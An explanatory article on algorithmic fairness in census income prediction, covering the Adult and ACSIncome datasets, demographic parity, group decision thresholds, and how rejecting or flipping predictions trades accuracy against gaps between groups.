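# Fairness and accuracy when income predictions on US census data are rejected or flipped

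## What do the income benchmarks ask, and how are accuracy and group gaps measured?

Predicting income from census records is a standard test problem in algorithmic fairness, the branch of machine learning that studies how automated decisions affect different groups of people. Researchers train a classifier (a program that sorts cases into classes) to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars in a year, using facts such as age, education, occupation and weekly working hours. Because the records also include the true answer and each person's sex and race, researchers can measure how often the predictions are right and how often members of each group are predicted to have a high income.

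In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) trained a random forest (a model that pools the votes of many decision trees) on US census data. It predicted a high income for 43 per cent of white men and 9 per cent of Black women. A developer can narrow a gap like this without changing the trained model, either by withholding some predictions and leaving those cases to a person, or by flipping some from high to low income or the reverse. Either step also changes how often the remaining predictions are right. Much of the evidence on how these steps affect group gaps and accuracy comes from two datasets, Adult and ACSIncome.

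### The Adult dataset

Adult holds 48,842 records from 1994. Barry Becker extracted them, and he and Ronny Kohavi donated them to a public archive of test data. The archive's page for the dataset, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), gives the source only as the "1994 Census database". In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the records to a supplement of the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of about 60,000 households, by matching Adult's columns one by one against the survey's variables. Becker kept only people over 16 who worked at least some hours a week and had an adjusted gross income (income after certain tax deductions) above 100 dollars.

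Each record has 14 features: age, type of employer, education (once as a category and once as a number), marital status, occupation, position in the household, race, sex, capital gains, capital losses, weekly hours, country of origin, and a sampling weight that the Census Bureau uses to make the survey representative. Many researchers drop the weight because it does not describe the person. Many also drop the 3,620 records with a missing value, leaving 45,222, as Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021) do in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*. Two studies that use Adult may therefore use slightly different sets of records.

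Sex has two values in Adult and race has five. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) reports that 66.9 per cent of the people are male, and that 85.4 per cent are White, 9.6 per cent Black, 3.2 per cent Asian or Pacific Islander, 1.0 per cent American Indian or Eskimo and 0.8 per cent other. The last three groups are so small that researchers often merge everyone who is not White into one group.

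About 24 per cent of the people in Adult have a high income. The share of high earners within a group is that group's base rate, and base rates differ widely between groups. *Classification Under Misspecification* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2020) reports that women make up 33.2 per cent of the file and high-earning women 3.6 per cent, so the base rate is about 11 per cent for women and 30 per cent for men. The same calculation gives 12.5 per cent for Black people and 25 per cent for everyone else. These figures are consistent with Ding and colleagues' finding that, in the underlying survey, 50,000 dollars was the 76th percentile of individual income overall but the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. The cut-off is high, and a different one would produce different gaps.

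### The ACSIncome dataset

Ding and colleagues built ACSIncome to replace the Adult dataset. It draws on the American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million households a year. The law requires recipients to respond. The national file for 2018 has 1,664,500 rows, one per person, from all fifty states and Puerto Rico. ACSIncome uses the same filters as Adult, keeping only people over 16 who usually worked at least one hour a week and had an income of at least 100 dollars.

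ACSIncome has ten features: age, class of worker, education, marital status, occupation, place of birth, relationship to the householder, weekly hours, sex and race. It omits Adult's capital gains and losses, but some of the remaining columns have many more categories. The *ACSIncome* page in the documentation for Fairlearn, an open-source fairness toolkit, reports over 500 occupations and over 200 places of birth, compared with 14 and 41 in Adult. Sex again has two codes. Race has nine, including three for American Indian and Alaska Native people and one for people of two or more races. Studies rarely keep all nine. Lenders and colleagues combined sex with three racial categories (white, Black and other) to get six groups, while Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, used four racial groups and did not group by sex.

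The labels also differ slightly. ACSIncome uses a person's own total income, although Cruz and Hardt describe it as household income. Adult's label appears to use adjusted gross income, according to documentation that Le Quy and colleagues quote. An income of 50,000 dollars was also easier to reach in 2018 than in 1994, so about 37 per cent of people in the national ACSIncome file are labelled as having a high income.

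The name "ACSIncome" can also refer to data from California alone. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2024) published the 195,665 Californian records for 2018 as *ACSIncome*. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) uses a file with the same number of records, in which about 41 per cent of people have a high income. Studies that report ACSIncome results may therefore have used different data, so it helps to check before comparing them.

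Both datasets include sex and race as features, so a model can use them directly unless the researcher removes them. Even then, other columns contain much of the same information. In Adult, for example, the values for position in the household include "husband" and "wife".

### The measures, on a small example

This example uses 200 invented people, in two groups of 100, and a base classifier, which is a trained model before any of its predictions are rejected or flipped.

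| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High income, predicted high | 30 | 10 |
| High income, predicted low | 10 | 10 |
| Low income, predicted high | 12 | 4 |
| Low income, predicted low | 48 | 76 |
| Base rate | 40% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 78% | 86% |
| False negative rate | 25% (10 of 40) | 50% (10 of 20) |
| False positive rate | 20% (12 of 60) | 5% (4 of 80) |
| Positive decision rate | 42% | 14% |

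Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. For the two groups together, it is 164 of 200, or 82 per cent. The false negative rate is the share of high-income people whom the classifier predicts to have a low income. The false positive rate is the share of low-income people whom it predicts to have a high income. The positive decision rate is the share of everyone in a group whom it predicts, rightly or wrongly, to have a high income.

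The gap is the difference between the groups' positive decision rates, here 42 minus 14, or 28 percentage points. With more than two groups, it is the range, the highest rate minus the lowest. Demographic parity means the gap is zero. Le Quy and colleagues use the older name, statistical parity, and keep the sign of the difference, so a negative value means the usually favoured group has the lower rate.

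Accuracy within a group can mislead. The classifier in the example is more accurate for group B than for group A, yet it misses half of group B's high earners and only a quarter of group A's. Accuracy can also mislead on Adult, where Ding and colleagues report that a logistic regression, a simple linear model, is 85 per cent accurate overall, 91.4 per cent on Black people and 92.7 per cent on women. The high group scores reflect how few Black people and women in the data earn more than 50,000 dollars. Predicting "low income" for every woman would be right about 89 per cent of the time.

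The size of a measured disparity depends on how finely researchers divide people into groups. Cruz and Hardt measured the largest difference between groups in either the true or the false positive rate. For their most accurate model on ACSIncome, it was 0.38 across four racial groups and 0.16 when they included only White and Black people. Comparing one model's largest gap among six groups with another's gap between two therefore doesn't show which model is fairer.

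One identity ties the measures together:

positive decision rate = base rate × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

For group A this is 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.42. Turned round, the identity yields a group's base rate when a study reports only the other three numbers:

base rate = (positive decision rate − false positive rate) / (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate)

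Lenders and colleagues report those three numbers for each group in their ACSIncome sample. The calculation below uses the numbers for their random forest when it predicts every case.

| Group | Positive decision rate | False negative rate | False positive rate | Base rate (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 43% | 33% | 24% | 44% |
| White women | 17% | 57% | 10% | 21% |
| Black men | 17% | 57% | 12% | 16% |
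| Black women | 9% | 60% | 5% | 11% |

The derived figures for Black men and women are rough because the inputs are rounded. For the two other models in the same study, a neural network and a boosted tree ensemble, the figures are 19 to 21 per cent for Black men and 12 to 14 per cent for Black women. Even so, the 34-point gap between white men and Black women in the predictions is about as large as the gap between their base rates. But the model misses a third of high-earning white men and well over half of the high earners in the other three groups.

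### Why neither number means much alone

A classifier that predicts "low income" for everybody is right for 76.07 per cent of people on Adult, according to the University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*, a copy of the original notes. Its positive decision rate is zero for men, for women and for every race, so the gap between groups is zero and it satisfies demographic parity exactly. Its error rates are also equal across groups, since it misses every high earner and makes no false positives. Predicting "high income" for everybody also gives a gap of zero, with an accuracy of 24 per cent.

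So neither a small gap nor an accuracy in the high seventies is impressive by itself. The same notes list the error rates of sixteen early learning algorithms on Adult. The best was right about 86 per cent of the time. The weakest, a nearest-neighbour method that copies the answer of the most similar person in the training data, was right 78.6 per cent of the time, less than three points better than always giving the same answer.

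The accuracy of the constant answer also varies between files, so comparing raw accuracies across samples is a poor way to judge which model has learned more. The constant answer is right for 63.1 per cent of people in the national ACSIncome file and about 59 per cent in the Californian one. In the sample that Lenders and colleagues used, it would be right for about 70 per cent, judging from the accuracy, precision and recall of their models. Their random forest, at 78 per cent accuracy, therefore beats it by about 8 points. A boosted tree model that Ding and colleagues trained on the national file has nearly the same accuracy, 79.7 per cent, but beats the constant answer by almost 17 points.

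### Rejecting and flipping predictions

A system rejects a case, or abstains, when it gives no automatic prediction and passes the case on, usually to a person. Coverage is the share of cases that still receive an automatic prediction, and selective accuracy is the accuracy on those cases. Formally, let h(x) be the classifier's prediction for a person with features x, let y be that person's true class, and let g(x) equal 1 if the system keeps the prediction and 0 if it rejects it. Coverage is then the average of g(x) over all cases, and selective accuracy is the probability that h(x) = y given that g(x) = 1.

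Suppose that in the example above the system rejects 40 of the 200 people, and that 16 of the classifier's 36 errors are among them. Coverage is then 80 per cent. Of the 160 remaining predictions, 140 are correct, so selective accuracy is 87.5 per cent, up from 82. The rise comes entirely from rejecting cases in which errors were more common. Rejection also makes the positive decision rate ambiguous, because the denominator can be the whole group or only members who still have a prediction. Lenders and colleagues use the second.

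Flipping changes a binary prediction to its opposite, from "low" to "high" or the reverse. Every case keeps a prediction, so flipping alone does not change coverage, and each flip either corrects an error or creates one. Flipping ten of group B's 86 "low" predictions to "high" raises the group's positive decision rate from 14 to 24 per cent and reduces the gap from 28 points to 18. Accuracy rises only if more than five of those ten people have a high income.

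### A stand-in for real decisions

Researchers use income prediction on Adult and ACSIncome as a stand-in for decisions such as lending or hiring, where a positive prediction would bring a loan or an interview. The people in these datasets answered a survey, their incomes are already on record, and no bank or employer acts on the predictions.

Researchers make this substitution for practical reasons. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) surveyed 558 articles on algorithmic fairness and counted 118 uses of Adult, more than of any other dataset. They value Adult and the next most popular datasets because the data come from real human processes, record sex or race, and have different base rates across groups. But they call Adult's prediction task "contrived" and recommend scepticism towards any broad real-world claim based on experiments with it. They also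 note that the records are noisy, because people tend to under-report their income in household surveys and the form caps capital gains at 99,999 dollars.

The income benchmarks leave out some of what matters in a real decision. A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay, but usually finds out only for those who got the loan, whereas the survey records an income for everyone. Wrongly refusing a loan and wrongly granting one harm different people by different amounts, but accuracy counts each as one error. The labels can also reflect discrimination. If a woman is labeled "low income" because her employer underpaid her for being a woman, a classifier that predicts "low income" for her is counted as correct, because accuracy measures agreement with the incomes people reported and not with what they deserved.

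Ding and colleagues intend ACSIncome for testing and comparing algorithms, not for adding to the social science research that uses census data to study income inequality. Researchers can use the two datasets to measure how far a method closes the gap on a given set of records and how many correct predictions it loses in doing so. A lender could not use them to work out how many wrongful refusals a smaller gap would justify.

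## Why does narrowing the gap cost accuracy, and why does the cost grow?

The most accurate classifier predicts, for each person, the answer that is more likely to be correct. Flipping replaces that answer with the less likely one, so a developer who narrows the gap this way should expect to lose some correct predictions. How many depends on whose predictions the developer flips. The accuracy a developer should expect to lose with each flip determines the shape of the trade-off curve, which shows the pairs of accuracy and gap that a developer can reach.

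### What one flip costs

Take all the people who share the same recorded features, and let p be the fraction of them who have a high income. For any one of these people, "high" is the right answer with probability p and "low" with probability 1 − p. The most accurate rule predicts "high" if p is above one half and "low" if it is below. A flip swaps the larger of the two probabilities for the smaller, so the expected loss of accuracy is the difference between them:

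cost of one flip = |p − (1 − p)| = |2p − 1|

Flipping the predictions for a hundred people with p = 0.52 from "high" to "low" reduces the expected number of correct predictions from 52 to 48, a loss of four. For a hundred people with p = 0.9, the loss is eighty. Flips therefore reduce accuracy least when p is close to one half, where the original prediction was little better than a guess.

Flipping a prediction narrows the gap only if it changes "high" to "low" in the favoured group (here, the one with the higher positive decision rate) or "low" to "high" in the other group. A sensible developer would start with the predictions whose probabilities are closest to one half in both groups, then move to those further away.

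This reasoning assumes p is the true probability, but a model only estimates it. Where the estimates are wrong, a flip can reduce accuracy by more than the formula implies, or even increase it.

### From the cost of a flip to group thresholds

How far to go in each group depends on the group's size. In a population of N people, a group with share s has sN members, so one flip moves its positive decision rate, and with it the gap, by 1/(sN). The same flip lowers overall accuracy by |2p − 1|/N. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the price of closing the gap with that flip:

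accuracy lost per unit of gap closed = s × |2p − 1|

Suppose the developer is willing to pay up to some price t. They should then make every gap-narrowing flip for which s × |2p − 1| is at most t, and no others. In the favoured group, this means flipping everyone with p between 1/2 and 1/2 + t/(2s). In the other group, it means flipping everyone with p between 1/2 − t/(2s) and 1/2. The result is the same as giving each group its own decision threshold:

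favoured group: 1/2 + t / (2 × its share)

other group: 1/2 − t / (2 × its share)

No other set of flips closes the same amount of gap with a smaller loss of accuracy, because it would have to leave out a flip that loses less than t in accuracy per unit of gap closed and include one that loses more. The last flips made on each side lose exactly t per unit, so t is also the slope of the trade-off curve at that point.

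Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban prove the result in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024). They write both the error rate and the gap as weighted sums of the classifier's decisions. Finding the most accurate rule for a given gap then becomes the same problem as finding the most powerful statistical test for a given rate of false alarms, which the Neyman-Pearson lemma solved in 1933. One corollary omits the 2 from the denominator of the threshold shift, but the paper's general formula includes it. An earlier version, Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng's *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022), and *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) also include it.

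Suppose the population is two thirds men and one third women, close to the mix in Adult, and men are the favoured group. At t = 0.1, the threshold is 0.5 + 0.1/(2 × 2/3) = 0.575 for men and 0.5 − 0.1/(2 × 1/3) = 0.35 for women. Closing the gap by one more percentage point by flipping women means flipping 1 per cent of them, or a third of a per cent of the population. Each flip loses |2 × 0.35 − 1| = 0.3 correct predictions on average, so accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points. Closing it by flipping men means flipping two thirds of a per cent of the population, with an average loss of 0.15 per flip, so accuracy also falls by 0.1 points. The two losses have to match, because otherwise the developer could gain accuracy at the same gap by flipping more people in the group with the smaller loss and fewer in the other.

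### Why the first reductions are almost free and the later ones are dear

At t = 0, both thresholds are one half and the next flip does not reduce expected accuracy. As t rises, the developer flips predictions the classifier was more confident about, so each flip loses more accuracy. How quickly the loss grows depends on how many people have each predicted probability.

The table below continues the example with an invented distribution in which each 0.01-wide interval of probability near 0.5 contains 0.5% of each group.

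| Slope t | Threshold, men | Threshold, women | Gap closed (points) | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 5.6 | 0.14 |
| 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 11.3 | 0.56 |
| 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 16.9 | 1.27 |
| 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 22.5 | 2.25 |

Closing the first 5.6 points of the gap lowered accuracy by 0.14 points, and closing the last 5.6 lowered it by 0.98, seven times as much. When people are spread evenly like this, the total accuracy loss grows with the square of the reduction in the gap, so doubling the reduction quadruples the loss.

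The number of correct predictions falls by much less than the number of flips, because many flips turn wrong predictions into right ones. At t = 0.1, the developer flips the predictions for 25 men and 25 women out of every 1,000 people, but the number of correct predictions falls by only about 6. Of the 25 women whose predictions change from "low" to "high", between 10 and 11 have a high income.

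Real scores are not spread evenly, so real curves will not follow the square exactly. But as the gap closes, each further point of reduction loses at least as much accuracy as the one before. Zeng and colleagues prove this for demographic parity and several other fairness measures. If a coin toss decides which of two rules on the best possible curve applies to each person, the mixture has a gap and an accuracy halfway between theirs. The best rule with that halfway gap must be at least as accurate as the mixture, so the second half of the reduction loses at least as much accuracy as the first.

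The argument applies to the best curve achievable under the true probabilities. A measured curve can have bumps because it comes from an imperfect model and a finite test set.

### Why the smaller group's threshold moves further

In the example, the women's threshold moves by 0.15 and the men's by 0.075. There are half as many women as men, so flipping one woman's prediction changes the women's rate by twice as much as flipping one man's changes the men's. Flipping a woman's prediction is therefore worth twice as large a loss in accuracy.

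When one group is very small, almost all the adjustment falls on it. Black people make up 9.6 per cent of Adult. At t = 0.05, the formula puts their threshold at 0.24, while the threshold for everyone else rises only to 0.53.

The formula also limits the loss of accuracy, because |2p − 1| is never more than 1. Flipping predictions in a group with share s therefore lowers accuracy by at most s points for each point the gap narrows. On the best curve for two groups, narrowing the gap by one point lowers accuracy by at most the smaller group's share of a point, which is about a third of a point for women in Adult and about a tenth for Black people. So a small loss of overall accuracy can accompany a large change in how the classifier treats a small group.

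With more than two groups, Zeng and colleagues show that exact demographic parity requires a threshold for each group of 1/2 plus t/(2 × its share), where t differs between groups, is positive for some and negative for others, and sums to zero across them. If the aim is only to reduce the gap between the highest and lowest rates, leaving the middle groups alone loses the least accuracy at first. Among the four groups that Lenders and colleagues report, the first flips would involve only white men, at 43 per cent, and Black women, at 9 per cent. Once Black women reach 17 per cent, the rate for white women and Black men, all three groups' rates have to rise together to raise the lowest rate further.

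Zeng and colleagues also cover the case where a developer may not use a person's group when making the prediction. The threshold then depends on how likely the person is to belong to each group, given their other features. In the population that is two thirds men, someone whose features make them two thirds likely to be a man keeps a threshold of exactly one half, because that likelihood is the same as the population average. A person listed as "husband" gets nearly the full shift for men.

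The accuracy lost by narrowing the gap therefore depends partly on how much the features that predict income also predict group membership. In *The cost of fairness in classification*, Menon and Williamson (2017) had already described the trade-off in terms of how closely the probability of the outcome aligns with the probability of belonging to the group.

### Could a cleverer method do better?

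Wilms and Heitz (2026) prove in *Fairness vs Performance* that, if the probabilities are known, no method that builds fairness into training can beat group thresholds applied to a finished model. They study the Pareto frontier, the set of rules that cannot be improved on one measure without getting worse on the other. They allow every possible rule for turning features into decisions, including random rules and rules that use the person's group, and find that every rule on the frontier applies a threshold to p within each group.

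The proof works by swapping two predictions. Suppose a rule predicts "high" for a woman with p = 0.4 and "low" for a woman with p = 0.6. Swapping these predictions keeps the women's positive decision rate the same but raises the expected number of correct predictions from 0.8 to 1.2. Any rule that is not a threshold allows such a swap, so it cannot be on the frontier.

The theorem also covers cases where the decision-maker gives different errors different weights, and cases where fairness depends on how much good or harm each decision does to the person. In some of these cases, the best rule accepts people below a threshold instead of above it. Wilms and Heitz give a synthetic example in which a positive decision helps people with the outcome and harms people without it, like a drug with severe side effects. At small gaps, the best rules accept the members of one group with the lowest probabilities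 first. This cannot happen when fairness is measured by the positive decision rate, because a positive prediction then counts the same for everybody.

It also follows that the frontier depends only on how p is distributed within each group. A developer can estimate the best possible curve from two histograms of p, one per group, without knowing which features produced them, and then check how far a given system falls short.

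Wilms and Heitz made such a comparison on Adult. They trained a logistic regression on 5,000 records without the sensitive attribute, tried every combination of 100 thresholds per group, and measured accuracy and gap on the other 40,222 records. They compared the best combinations with PF-SMG, a method by Suyun Liu and Luis Nunes Vicente that searches for good trade-offs during training and does not use the sensitive attribute either. The group thresholds gave better trade-offs along the whole curve.

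Access to group membership does not fully explain the difference, because PF-SMG was still behind at the most accurate point, where both groups should have the same threshold. Wilms and Heitz sorted people into 25 bins by estimated probability and found that PF-SMG's decisions changed gradually from "low" to "high" around one half, whereas the best rule switches sharply. They also chose their best threshold pairs on the same records they used to report the results, which makes their curve look better than it is, though the effect should be small with 40,222 records.

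At a gap of five percentage points, PF-SMG had learned to apply a lower threshold to one group and a higher one to the other, again without sharp cutoffs, although it was never told anyone's group. The other features evidently held enough information for it to approximate the best rule. Wilms and Heitz call this a single anecdotal observation, but it is what the formula for unseen groups predicts. If explicit group thresholds count as discrimination, it is unclear how the law should treat a system that makes nearly the same decisions without being told anyone's group, and Wilms and Heitz leave that question open.

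### How the spread of scores shapes the curve

Two models can have the same accuracy at demographic parity and still have very different curves. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, trace the difference to the people whose scores lie between one half and the threshold that gives exact parity. Starting from exact parity, they calculate how much accuracy the model regains as the developer tolerates a larger gap. The gain is the sum of |2p − 1| over everyone whose prediction returns to its original value, which equals the accuracy lost by flipping those predictions.

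For a given accuracy at parity, a curve is therefore better when these people cluster near the parity threshold rather than near one half. Suppose parity puts the women's threshold at 0.35 and so flips 100 women to "high". If they all have p = 0.36, relaxing parity slightly returns them all to "low" and regains 28 correct predictions. If they all have p = 0.49, returning them to "low" regains only two.

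This is consistent with the earlier finding that flipping predictions near one half loses the least accuracy, because the two statements start from different ends of the curve. When many people are near one half, a developer loses little accuracy by moving to parity and so has little to regain by moving back. Sakata and Fukuchi hold the accuracy at parity fixed, so in their analysis a large amount to regain means a more accurate classifier everywhere else on the curve.

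They built a training method on this idea. It reshapes the features so that scores gather near the parity threshold, then applies ordinary group thresholds. They compared it with three methods that handle fairness during training and with FairBayes, Zeng and colleagues' method of applying group thresholds to a normally trained model. They measured each method by the area its curve covers in the accuracy-gap plane, where a larger area is better.

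| Method | Area covered, Adult | Area covered, CelebA (face images) |
|---|---|---|
| Sakata and Fukuchi's method | 0.801 ± 0.038 | 0.820 ± 0.005 |
| FairBayes (plain group thresholds) | 0.785 ± 0.041 | 0.726 ± 0.026 |
| FairBiNN | 0.755 ± 0.055 | 0.692 ± 0.045 |
| EPO | 0.724 ± 0.072 | 0.773 ± 0.060 |
| YOTO | 0.649 ± 0.047 | 0.607 ± 0.146 |

Reshaping the scores helped a good deal on the face images, but on Adult the gain over plain thresholds was well within the variation between the five runs. A second measure, which penalises bad points on the curve, was also almost equal, at 0.251 against 0.253. Adult has only 14 features, most of them simple categories, and an ordinary model may already use nearly all the information they contain about income, which would leave little for a better training method to add. Sakata and Fukuchi did not test ACSIncome.

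### Does better data remove the trade-off?

Researchers have sometimes improved fairness and accuracy together, and *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) cites cases in which they did so by collecting more data or correcting for bias in the data they had. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) trained random forests on samples of different sizes from the Adult dataset. Increasing the sample from 1,000 records to 10,000 reduced the difference between men's and women's false negative rates by 40 per cent, with no fairness constraint. They argue that giving up accuracy for fairness makes sense only if the model is already close to the best possible one and there are no further useful variables to measure.

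That advice concerns differences in error rates, which would vanish if a model made no errors. But even a perfect classifier on Adult would have a 19-point gap in positive decision rates, because about 30 per cent of the men and 11 per cent of the women in the data have high incomes.

Closing that gap would also lose a lot of accuracy. With perfect information every p is 0 or 1, so even the first flips each make a correct prediction wrong. Flipping only women's predictions would lose the least accuracy, a third of a point per point of gap, or about 6 points in total. Accuracy would still be 94 per cent at parity, well above what any real model achieves on Adult. Better information raises the whole curve but makes it steeper near its most accurate end. A model that can start narrowing the gap with almost no loss of accuracy can do so because many of its predictions are uncertain.

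### Is the trade-off an artefact of biased labels?

If the labels are biased against a group, a classifier that corrects the bias scores lower on accuracy than one that reproduces it. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) describes this problem and proposes measuring both fairness and accuracy on data from a "fair world" with the bias removed, where improving one may also improve the other.

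The objection is exactly right under some conditions. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2024) extend earlier work by Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl. They assume that two groups have the same true base rate and that the most accurate rule gives both the same positive decision rate. Even this rule is wrong for a fraction δ of people, because the outcome is partly unpredictable. Only the disadvantaged group's records are biased. Some of its members are missing, and a fraction ν of the true positives who remain are labeled negative.

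A developer who has only the biased records can sometimes recover the most accurate rule for the true outcomes by imposing a fairness constraint. Sharma and Deshpande give the exact conditions, both for demographic parity and for equal opportunity, the requirement that all groups have the same false negative rate. If no records are missing and the disadvantaged group has share r, their condition for demographic parity simplifies to:

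ν < (1 − 2δ) / (2r(1 − δ))

A parity constraint can undo less bias when the outcome is less predictable, meaning δ is higher. For a group that makes up a third of the population, with δ = 0.2, the constraint can undo the bias unless the bias has changed every positive label. With δ = 0.4, it can do so only if the bias has changed fewer than half of them.

Suppose, for example, that r = 1/3, δ = 0.2 and ν = 0.5, that the best rule picks out 30 per cent of each group, and that 80 per cent of the people it picks are truly positive. In the disadvantaged group, half of those positives are wrongly recorded as negative, so only 40 per cent of the people picked appear positive. A classifier trained on these records without a constraint predicts "negative" for the entire group. Demographic parity forces it to flip 30 per cent of the group, or 10 per cent of the population, to "positive". Measured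 on the recorded labels, each flip reduces the expected number of correct predictions by 0.2, and accuracy falls by 2 points. This loss is due entirely to the wrong labels, because on the true outcomes each flip adds 0.6 expected correct predictions and accuracy rises by 6 points.

The results above require a clear separation between likely positives and likely negatives. Real data rarely has one, but Sharma and Deshpande find that rejecting the uncertain cases creates it. With rejection allowed, the result for equal opportunity extends to any distribution of data, as long as the best classifier with a reject option already satisfies equal opportunity on the cases it keeps.

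Income data fits these assumptions less well. The models describe a true outcome that somebody recorded wrongly, as when a biased manager gives a good employee a bad rating. Pay discrimination changes the income itself, and the record can still be accurate. The theory would apply if one group under-reported its income more often than another.

One can still apply the theory by taking the target to be the income each person would have had without discrimination. The recorded label is then a biased measure of that target, and ν is the share of women who would have earned more than 50,000 dollars but did not because of their sex. Neither dataset contains ν, and knowing it would not be enough, because discrimination can also affect people's occupations and working hours, which are features in the data. The measured loss of accuracy depends heavily on where the bias enters. In simulations in *On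 the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), enforcing demographic parity lowered accuracy only slightly when historical bias affected one feature, and considerably when it affected another.

The recovery result for demographic parity also requires the groups to have equal base rates once the bias is removed. On Adult, 30 per cent of men and 11 per cent of women have a high income, so discrimination would have to be keeping nearly two thirds of the women who should have a high income below the threshold. Someone who attributes the whole difference between men's and women's incomes to unfair treatment, including differences in hours and occupation, may accept that figure. On a narrower view, discrimination in pay might keep only a fifth of those women below the threshold, which would make the corrected base rate for women about 14 per cent. Some of the flips that count as errors on the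 benchmark would then be right, but a rule that enforced full demographic parity would still lose accuracy, even when judged against the corrected incomes.

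## What does flipping predictions near the threshold achieve, and at what price?

In 2012 Faisal Kamiran, Asim Karim and Xiangliang Zhang proposed a simple way to narrow the gap, which they called reject option classification. The developer picks a band of probabilities around one half, where the base classifier's predictions are least reliable. Inside the band, everyone from the disadvantaged group gets a positive prediction and everyone from the advantaged group gets a negative one. Predictions outside the band do not change.

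Despite its name, the method rejects no cases. The developer replaces the classifier's answers inside the band, so coverage stays at 100 per cent and no case goes to a person. AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit that includes the method, likewise defines it as assigning favourable and unfavourable outcomes by group near the decision boundary. The method's results are therefore evidence about flipping predictions and don't show the effect of human review.

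### A band is a pair of thresholds

Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2017) describe the full method in *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*. The developer trains a classifier without the sensitive attribute, here sex, and uses it to estimate each person's probability p of a high income. The developer then chooses a number θ between 0.5 and 1, and the band covers everyone with p between 1 − θ and θ.

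With θ = 0.6, a woman with p = 0.45 moves from "low" to "high" and a man with p = 0.55 moves from "high" to "low". A woman with p = 0.55 is also inside the band, but her prediction was already "high" and doesn't change. This is the same as giving women a threshold of 0.4 and men a threshold of 0.6, or 1 − θ and θ in general.

Using the band is equivalent to treating a wrong "low" prediction for a woman as θ/(1 − θ) times as bad as a wrong "high" prediction, and the reverse for men. This ratio is 1.5 at θ = 0.6 and 9 at θ = 0.9.

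The two thresholds always lie equally far from one half, but the optimal thresholds do so only when the groups are the same size. Otherwise, the smaller group's threshold should move further. The table below shows how much this matters when the larger group is favoured. It uses the invented distribution from the previous section, and all four rows close 11.3 points of the gap.

| Groups | Rule | Threshold, larger group | Threshold, smaller group | Accuracy lost (points) |
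|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men (two thirds), women (one third) | Optimal | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Men (two thirds), women (one third) | Symmetric band | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Everyone else (90.4%), Black people (9.6%) | Optimal | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Everyone else (90.4%), Black people (9.6%) | Symmetric band | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.63 |

When the groups compared are men and women, the symmetric band loses an eighth more accuracy than necessary. When they are Black people and everyone else, it loses almost three times as much as necessary, because it flips many predictions in the large group, where each flip barely changes the group's rate.

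Kamiran and colleagues argue that the loss of accuracy is the smallest possible for any given θ. This holds for a fixed number of flips, because the band picks the least certain predictions first, but other thresholds can reduce the gap by the same amount with a smaller loss. In the example with men and women, 50 flips per 1,000 people inside a symmetric band lose 5 correct predictions and narrow the gap by 10 points. The same number of flips at the optimal thresholds loses 5.6 and narrows the gap by 11.3 points, which is a slightly smaller loss per point.

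The symmetric band also reduces the total number of positive predictions. To close 11.3 points, it flips predictions from positive to negative for about 38 men per 1,000 people and from negative to positive for about 19 women. The optimal thresholds flip 25 of each. If a positive prediction stands for a loan or an interview, fewer people receive one under the symmetric band.

### What happened on Adult

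Kamiran and colleagues tested the method on the 16,281 records of Adult's test file, 5,421 of them women. They used ten-fold cross-validation, predicting each tenth of the records with a model trained on the other nine tenths. They measured discrimination as the gap between the share of all men and the share of all women who received a positive decision. They gradually raised θ from 0.5, which leaves every prediction unchanged, until the gap reached zero. The gap shrank fairly smoothly, and accuracy stayed between 81.5 and 86.5 per cent. Averaging the probabilities of a logistic regression and a decision tree gave a better trade-off between accuracy and discrimination than the logistic regression alone.

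Reaching zero took a θ of around 0.9. At that setting, a man needs an estimated probability above about 0.9 for a positive prediction, while a woman needs one above only about 0.1. The band then contains many predictions that were not uncertain in any ordinary sense, so "flipping near the threshold" is a good description only at lower values of θ.

The width of the band has to be set by counting yes-or-no predictions. *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification* shows that making a model's probabilities independent of group does not make its yes-or-no predictions independent of group. Suppose everyone in one group has p = 0.3, while half of the other group has p = 0 and half has p = 0.6. Both groups average 0.3, but with a threshold of 0.5 their positive decision rates are 0 and 50 per cent respectively. In the paper, modifying reject option classification to equalise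 the actual predictions drastically improved its fairness.

Kamiran and colleagues also tried two other ways of choosing which predictions to flip. The first trains several different classifiers and flips predictions where they disagree. On Adult, a logistic regression and a decision tree gave different predictions for 6.6 per cent of people. Adding two more kinds of classifier raised this to 9.5 per cent, and in general more disagreement meant a smaller gap and lower accuracy. The second gives each person in the band the most common label among the most similar people of the opposite sex, and it produced much the same curve as the plain band. Methods that combine flips with real rejection also use this idea.

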